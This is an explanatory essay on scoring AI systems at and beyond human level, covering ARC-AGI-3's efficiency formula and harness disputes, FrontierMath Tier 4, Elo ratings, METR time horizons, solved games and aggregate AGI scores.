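X leads Y by 1.25 to 1 with the first panel and trails by the same ratio with the second, even though the systems' raw scores are the same in both rows. Dividing by the human score makes a point worth more on tasks where people score low. With the second panel, a point on the second task counts four times as much as a point on the first, which favours Y.

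Capping the scores at 100% reverses the winner in both rows but doesn't remove the problem. X then averages 75% and Y 100% against the first panel, while X averages 100% and Y 75% against the second.

Fleming and Wallace (1986) described the same effect in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, a paper about measuring computer speeds relative to a reference machine. They recommended the geometric mean, which for two results is the square root of their product. X gets √(2 × 0.5) = 1 against the first panel and √(1 × 1) = 1 against the second. Y also gets 1 both times, so the systems tie whichever panel we use.

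This works because the human scores cancel out when we divide one system's geometric mean by the other's. They remain in each system's own percentage, so if people scored 20 on both tasks, X and Y would still tie, but at 50%. The choice of panel therefore doesn't affect how the geometric mean ranks systems, but it can affect how close they appear to human level.

It also has trouble with Atari results. DQN's zero on Montezuma's Revenge would bring its geometric mean to zero, whatever it did on the other 48 games, and a program that did worse than random would have no meaningful value. (Averages that penalise weak abilities less severely are also possible.)

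### ARC-AGI-3's Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to François Chollet's ARC puzzles, measures how many actions a player needs. Its 135 small, turn-based games are played on a grid of coloured cells, and players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, treats taking few actions when first encountering a game as a sign of efficient learning. There is no need to subtract a score for random play, because random play almost never completes a level after the introductory one.

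The foundation had about ten members of the public play each game once at a test centre in San Francisco. For each level, it ranks only the people who completed it by the number of actions they took, then uses the upper median as the human baseline, which is third place among four or five people.

The foundation originally used the second-best player as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the baseline too dependent on luck, since one early choice in a game could rule out the lowest possible count. But the median is also unreliable when few players finish. Only two of 12 players completed the last level of a game called sp80, so the slower of the two sets the baseline for that level.

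If the human baseline is h actions and the agent takes a actions, the level score is

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

With a baseline of 20 actions, the formula gives the following results.

| Agent's actions | h/a | (h/a)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 115% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4% |

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline on every level of every game scores 25%. Without the square, it would score 50%, which the foundation considered too generous. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason or run code for any length of time between them. In official tests, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

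The foundation's documents are inconsistent about whether the cap applies before or after squaring. An equation in the technical report applies it before, which would allow a level score of 1.15² = 132%, but the text around the equation gives 115% as the highest level score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the current documentation, squares the ratio and limits a level's score to 1.15. Banwait's *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also applies the cap after squaring. An agent gets the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline if the cap applies after squaring, or about 13% fewer if it applies before.

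The level scores are then combined into a game score. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because the early levels are easy. A second limit, the environment cap, prevents the game score from exceeding the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.

Suppose an agent finishes the first four levels of a five-level game with very few actions but fails the fifth. Its weighted average is

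(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 1.15 / 15 = 76.7%

The environment cap is 10/15, so the agent scores 66.7%. It would get the same score if it had only matched people on those four levels. An agent that finished all five levels with about 22% more actions than people would also score 66.7%. The second agent can finish the game and the first can't, which is an important difference in what they can do.

The public games have between six and ten levels, so failing the last level lowers the score less than it would in a game with fewer levels. A system that fails only the last level can score at most 71.4% in a six-level game and 81.8% in a ten-level game. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

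ARC Prize changed the formula twice around the benchmark's launch. According to its changelog, it added the square and the level weights on 9 March 2026, then raised the level cap from 100% to 115% and added the environment cap on 14 April.

### What people score on ARC-AGI-3

The technical report contrasts people, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with leading AI systems, which scored below 1% in March 2026. The two figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person would score 100%.

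In ARC Prize's data on the 25 public games, people made 342 attempts and completed every level in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

Failed levels account for much of the gap between 48% and 100%, but the formula also contributes. A person who needs half the baseline number of actions gets 115% for the level, while one who needs twice the baseline gets 25%. Their average is 70%, even though both differ from the baseline by a factor of two.

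In *momom2's Shortform*, forum critic momom2 calls the contrast between 100% and 1% "basically p-hacking" and says the metric penalizes anything below human level while preventing any measurement above it. The complaint about the headline contrast is fair, because it compares what some person managed on each game with a machine's average efficiency. A comparison with the average tester would still have shown a very large gap in March, roughly 48% to 0.5%.

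The baseline is now the median finisher, and systems have since scored 8%, 30%, 35% and 72%, so the scale can separate systems below the baseline. The critic therefore goes too far in also considering the score close to a binary test of whether a system matches the best human.

### Results from March to December 2026

The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models scored below 0.50%, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

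Scores rose quickly in the summer. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar gaps for later models.

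| Model | Month of 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the harness behind Fable's 97.7%, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses only these two.)

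The choice of harness changes which of the two November models scores higher. Fable leads by about 11 points with the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two with the adapter. The harness can also change whether a model looks better or worse than people. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% seems well below human level if read as a percentage of human performance, but it is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. That comparison is approximate because the estimate comes from the public games and Astra played a harder private set.

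These results are also much higher than those of most small models. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the original ARC puzzles in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Which harness is fair?

OpenAI began the dispute in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Its researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

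OpenAI argues that these settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The comparison with people also supports its case, because human players remember their plans from one move to the next, and nobody would expect them to score well if they forgot those plans after every move.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that using one setup with no company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. The foundation is more concerned that a harness can contain human solutions. In one variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying three other games. In bp35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. A high score with such a harness may show how well its designers anticipated the game.

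This is a good reason to exclude harnesses designed for ARC-AGI-3, but a weaker objection to the Provider Adapter. Remembering earlier reasoning and summarising a long conversation help with almost any long task, and neither gives the model information about how to play. However, the adapter means that models no longer share a setup, so a comparison between two companies partly reflects the quality of their memory software. Outsiders also can't inspect the reasoning that the software preserves.

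The Standard harness isn't neutral either. It lowers Fable 5.2's score by about 16 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by about 48, so it may partly measure how well a model performs after losing its own reasoning. It is better for comparing models under identical restrictions, while the adapter is better for judging whether a system, as normally used, learns new games as efficiently as people do.

Both sides of a comparison should use the same harness. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%, and news reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, the new model scored 62.7%.

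Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The harness had a large effect, but the article's title overstates it. Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's July test and scored only 38.3%, on easier games, so most of the gain from 38.3% to 99.9% must come from the newer model.

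How a harness presents the game can matter as much as memory. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the game ls20 in several forms. The human baseline for that level is about 10 actions.

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| Grid as rows of numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| Image | 12 to 24 |
| Image and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to write code | 6 |

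Under the squared formula, 24 actions would earn about 17% for the level, 12 actions about 69%, and 6 actions the maximum of 115%. Banwait concludes that perception holds models back more than planning does, but the foundation's report says perception is not the limiting factor, since models can solve some games from the numbers with the right strategy. Banwait ran each version only once, on one level, so the experiment can't settle the question. It does show that small changes in the setup can move a level score from zero to the maximum.

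The ARC Prize competition also limits the hardware, with entrants running their systems offline for nine hours on a single graphics processor. Banwait's system scored 16.53 under these conditions. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56 for a system built on the same open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Frieder's system keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules for each game, but it also uses a compressed version of the model, and one of its entries had further training. The 59-point difference therefore can't be attributed to the harness alone.

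### What a capped 100% means

GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% means that it completed every level of every game in the test set. The environment cap guarantees this, because a single failed level would have lowered the average. The scoring rules don't require a system with 100% to match or beat the median person's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize says that such a system has done so.

In a five-level game, an agent that earns 115% on the first four levels needs only 70% on the last to reach 100% overall, so it can use almost 20% more actions than the baseline there. If it instead earns 115% on levels 2 to 5, its weighted total is already above 100%, so it can take five times the human number of actions on the first level and still score 100%. This is how GPT-6 Astra could score 99.9% while beating the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation raised the level cap so that one poor level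 wouldn't spoil an otherwise excellent result.

The score also can't show how far a system is ahead of the human baseline. If the baseline is 20 actions on every level, an agent that always takes 18 and an agent that always takes 5 both get 100%. A score of 100% doesn't show that an agent is superhuman, because the baseline is the median of the people who finished, and the best of them may have needed fewer than 18 actions. Comparing action counts directly could show whether it is, since the foundation already records the fewest actions anyone took on each level at a first attempt and an estimate of the fewest possible for a player who knows the game.

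The score also depends on which games are used. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the system Tycho with 100% on the public games in July, when the best official score was about 30%. Anyone can study the public games in advance, and ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. On the private games, GPT-6.2 Astra and its nearest rivals are now within about three points of one another. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

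## What can be measured once a system has passed the best humans?

A system becomes superhuman at a task when it does better than the best person, and it keeps that label however much it improves. A chess program that wins 51 of 100 decisive games against the world champion is superhuman, and so is one that wins all 100. The class has no upper limit except on tasks where someone has worked out the best possible result. Systems that achieve that result belong to the "optimal" class of the five-class scale.

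Accuracy has the same defect near 100%. Suppose the earlier long multiplication test contains no numbers longer than six digits. A system reliable up to ten digits scores 100%, and so does one reliable up to ten thousand. A capped human-normalised score loses the same information. Anyone can write longer multiplications in seconds, but in most subjects experts need a long time to write harder questions, and AI systems may soon solve those too.

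### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the next score in the table. The last three scores come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, as reproduced by the software company Vellum.

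| Model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% |

The first three scores come from the original 48 problems and the last three from the version that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, so the rows don't all describe the same test. The last three match 30, 36 and 40 correct answers out of 41, which would make each problem worth about 2.4 points.

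OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" Tier 4, which is true for Astra because a better model could solve only about one more problem. But Fable 5.1 still had about five problems left and Opus 5 about eleven, so the top scores were too spread out to meet Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation. Tier 4 could still measure improvements in most models, though no longer in the leading one.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, so this access may have helped its models. Epoch AI found no sign of this for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Access can't explain much of Astra's result either, because if Astra missed only one problem in total, it solved nearly all of the held-back ones.

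The table gives the order of the models much more reliably than the distances between them. Opus 5 scored about 35 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, and Astra scored about 10 points higher than Fable 5.1, but the second step could still be the larger gain in mathematical ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes this argument about benchmarks in general, and adds that on a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success matters more than later improvements in the success rate. Accuracy can't show whether progress is speeding up, because that requires a scale with meaningful distances.

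### Elo ratings

In a game, evaluators can replace the fixed list of questions with opponents, who can get stronger as the system does. The physicist Arpad Elo developed the standard rating method for chess. It predicts player A's average score against player B from the difference between their ratings, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A's rating is 800 points higher than B's, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, and E is 1/1.01, which is 99%.

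| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual result, E is the expected result, and K is a constant. With K = 10, a player gains 5 points for beating an equal but only 0.1 for beating someone rated 800 points lower. A program that plays only people therefore almost stops gaining points once it is far ahead of them, however much better it becomes.

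Once a system almost always beats the best humans, more games against people would reveal little about how strong it is. Suppose engine P is rated 800 points above the world champion and engine Q 1,000 points above. In 100 games against the champion, P would score about 99 on average and Q about 99.7, so both might well win every game. But if each plays 100 games against engine R, which is rated 600 points above the champion, P should score about 76 and Q about 91, which is a clear difference. Engine R's rating has to come from games against slightly weaker engines, and so on down to programs that people can sometimes beat. Ratings far above human level therefore depend on games between machines, which are also easy to play by the thousand.

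Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best chess engines are rated around 3600 on engine lists. If these ratings were on the same scale, the gap of roughly 700 points would give the engine an expected score of about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. But the human and engine lists use separate pools of players, and each has an arbitrary zero point, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, so the size of the gap depends on how well the two lists have been aligned.

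The method also assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to another. If Q usually beats P and P usually beats the champion, Q should beat the champion more reliably than P does. This assumption can fail when a program has a weakness that its usual opponents don't exploit. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a flaw that another program had found. Ratings from games between ordinary Go programs would have predicted almost no wins.

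Ratings also become less informative as play approaches perfection. If perfect play leads to a draw, as it does in noughts and crosses, two perfect players draw every game and their rating gap is zero. Strong chess engines already draw so often from the normal starting position that testers use openings that favour one side and have the engines play each opening from both sides.

### METR's time horizon

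Most work has no opponent, so METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures how long a task takes skilled people. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

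METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In one common form, the probability that an agent with horizon h completes a task that takes people a time t is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the item response theory curve, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The slope, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 27 hours and an invented slope of 0.6, the formula gives these results.

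| Time the task takes people | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 6.75 hours | 77% |
| 13.5 hours | 65% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% |

The same agent would have an 80% horizon of only about five and a half hours.

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, which implies an average doubling time of about 4.2 months over the next 20 months, although the tasks have changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

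A time horizon can keep doubling after an accuracy score has reached its maximum, as long as somebody supplies longer tasks. But equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to re-estimate how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes humans, without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

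### The cost of longer tasks

Time horizons have a similar saturation problem. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted success curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate greatly.

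Longer tasks are expensive to include in a benchmark because people have to be timed on them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a forum essay, estimates that a modest extension, with two specialists timed on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours, would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the same exercise a year later would need about 32,000 hours. Evaluators would also have to start long before the models arrived, because timing a person on a task that takes two months of work takes at least two months.

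With so few people per task, the human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with that uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task looks shorter than it is when only the people who finished are counted. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because an error that doubles all the human times turns horizons of 10 and 20 hours into 20 and 40, which are still one doubling apart. The error would change the doubling time if METR had used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

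The claim that horizons double every few months is better established than the claim that one model's horizon is 27 hours rather than 15 or 50.

Some important work is hard to score, whether the task is short or long. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but evaluators need people to judge a research idea, and those people may disagree or may not know for months whether the idea was good.

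### Long horizons, speed and quality

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works on them. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go. An agent with a short horizon can still be far faster than any person. Two agents with the same horizon may also differ in speed, with one taking an hour on a task that takes the other a day.

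A long time horizon also does not mean superhuman quality. An agent at its 50% horizon fails half the time on tasks that skilled people have usually managed to finish. Scoring is pass or fail, so a barely adequate program scores the same as a brilliant one. Each task normally needs a human completion time, so most are tasks that people can do. The scale therefore measures how much human work a system can replace, not how far its best work exceeds theirs. Direct comparisons with people are better evidence of superhuman quality. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. In the optimisation tasks, the aim is to make a program as fast or accurate as possible, so the results can also show how far a model outperforms people.

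The people are also new to each task. METR compares them to a freelance contractor or a new employee. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, so a task that METR rates at two hours could take the person who wrote the code 20 minutes.

A model's time horizon is an average over uneven results, even within software. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could split them up. It reserves the longer times for work in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

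Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's own measurements of those models, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. Even so, a gap that large is good reason not to treat a horizon on self-contained tasks as the length of ordinary office work that a company can delegate to AI, and METR gives the same warning.

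### Solved games

If the best possible result on a task has been proven, evaluators can measure how far a system falls short of it without comparing the system with people or other machines. Researchers can find this result for a game by working backwards from the finished positions, which they label as wins, losses or draws. An earlier position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. The remaining positions are draws. In a small enough game, this procedure labels the opening position.

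Checkers has been solved and is a draw with perfect play. Chess is far too large to solve, but researchers have labelled every position with seven or fewer pieces as a win, draw or loss. An evaluator can give an engine a sample of those positions and count how often its move turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. Zero mistakes is the best possible result, and an engine that makes one mistake in a million moves is measurably worse than one that makes none, although no human player could tell them apart.

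With a Rubik's Cube, we can measure how many moves a solution takes beyond the shortest one possible. In 2010, researchers showed that every scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. If the shortest solution for one scramble is 18 moves, a program that takes 20 is two moves above that, and a person who takes 60 is 42 above it. These differences would stay the same if everyone else improved.

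A perfect player doesn't always earn the highest rating. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. A program that notices such habits would win more games against weak players, but a clever opponent could exploit it in turn. The same is true of poker. In 2015, researchers found a strategy for one two-player version so close to perfect that a person couldn't detect its remaining weakness in a lifetime of play. That strategy could still win less money from poor players than a program designed to exploit them.

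### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Proven limits also exist for algorithms, and AI reached a famous one, for matrix multiplication, in 2026. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The usual method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. For very large matrices, doubling n multiplies the work by about 2^ω.

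| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 8.00 times |
| Volker Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7.00 times |
| Best result by 2024 | 2.371 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | 2.258 | 4.78 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, his method takes a number of steps that grows as the matrix width raised to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Decades of work lowered that exponent to 2.371339, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) cites a further human improvement to 2.371177, a change only in the fourth decimal place. OpenAI's AI-generated proof then lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, by starting from the multiplication of polynomials.

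The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, so ω can't be below 2, and until November nobody had proved a higher minimum. If the minimum was 2, the October method had removed only about a third of the remaining distance, reducing it from 0.371 to 0.25. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the result to every number system in which division works. It also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients could give a bound below 9/4, but left open whether a completely different method could.

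OpenAI's second AI-generated proof, released on 24 November, established that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) explains the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. An algorithm that beat 9/4 could be used to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separately proven minimum, which is a contradiction. The October method's distance from the known limit therefore fell from 0.25 to zero, although the method hadn't changed. Without the proof, the many researchers who expected the true exponent to be 2 would have continued to think that 9/4 could be improved.

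The proof of the exponent is formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports rebuilding the proof and passing it through two separate checkers.

The proof also shows that multiplying tables of size n takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the usual method. The true minimum for that size could be well above 500 million, because an optimal exponent only describes how the work grows as tables get larger. Maier notes that the result doesn't change practical computing. A method with a larger exponent can be faster on every table that anyone will multiply.

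Sometimes a limit is much easier to prove. Multiplying an n² × n table by an n × n² table produces n⁴ entries, so any method needs at least about n⁴ steps. Amanov and colleagues show that the new approach needs barely more than that, so it is close to optimal for tables of this shape.

The exponent 9/4 is a property of the algorithm, not of the AI system that found it. Several human researchers re-proved the October result within weeks, and anyone who uses their versions gets the same exponent. A later model can't improve on it, although it might find a shorter proof or do the work at a fraction of the cost. To compare the models, evaluators would have to record how much help and computing power each one needed, or give them other open problems. Most work has no provable limit like this. Nobody can prove how good a medical diagnosis or a legal argument could be, because nobody has defined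 the best possible result precisely enough.

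## What is lost when strengths and weaknesses are combined into one number?

An Elo rating or a proven limit describes performance at one task. General-purpose systems do many tasks, and people often average the results into one figure. Such an average is compensatory, meaning that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. The invented system in the first section averaged 77%, although it was superhuman at multiplication and worse than the median person at reading. Real systems can be even more uneven.

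### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores how close a system is to AGI, which it defines as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains of ability, each worth ten percentage points. The domains are drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test results rise and fall together.

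| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
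| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The framework describes tasks but doesn't supply a fixed set of questions. People grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and two graders may reach different totals. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes 100% as the human level, but Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard than that may suggest. They require mastery of every area tested, which they distinguish from merely having a college degree. A typical graduate might well score below 100%, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean it did 57% as well as a typical graduate.

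The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no 2026 model has an official score. Although the two rows describe older models, they still show clearly what a total score leaves out.

### Ability above the ceiling and the zero below it

GPT-5 has all ten points in mathematics, so further progress there can't raise its score. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, but if both can do the ordinary mathematics on the list, both get ten points. Credit for speed is also capped. GPT-4 already had the single point for writing quickly in 2023, and a model that wrote a thousand times faster would get no more.

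The ceiling has the same purpose as the cap in some averages of Atari scores, but strengths below it still compensate for weaknesses. GPT-5's full marks in reading and mathematics offset its zero for long-term memory storage, and readers can't tell from the 57% total that it scored zero there. A system that scored 57% in every domain would have the same total, but it would fail more than two-fifths of the mathematics and remember a good part of yesterday's conversation.

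Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of "amnesia" that made it much less useful, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

The increase from 27% to 57% is also hard to interpret without the separate scores for each ability. Ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. None came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

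The total also depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%.

Each domain score is itself a total. GPT-5 gets seven points for on-the-spot reasoning, with full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe, half marks for induction, and none for working out a hidden rule from feedback. It has at least one such zero in seven of the ten domains. A profile of ten scores loses much less information than a single total, but it still hides the zeros within domains.

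### Averages that penalise unevenness

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system needs adequate ability in every domain, and that an average should penalise gaps. The proposal uses the generalised mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, this is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The generalized mean with exponent p is the ordinary average when p = 1. It is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. When p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The lower the exponent, the more a weak score pulls down the result. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18, while two scores of 50 give 50 each time.

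Fourati's final measure is the average height of the curve between p = −1 and p = 1, rather than its height at a single exponent. Fourati calls this average the area under the curve.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Area measure | 7 | 24 |

(The paper gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58, one point more than the published total of 57.)

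Fourati considers 24% more realistic than 58%, partly because two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test reasoning. This is weak support because the percentage a model solves depends on how hard the puzzles are, and the same models could have scored close to 58% on an easier set.

### The floor under a zero

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with a small number, equivalent to 0.0001% of full marks in the published results. Recalculating the geometric mean from the original rows with other replacement values gives very different results.

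| Floor for a zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 49% | 2 |
| 1% | 9% | 39% | 4 |
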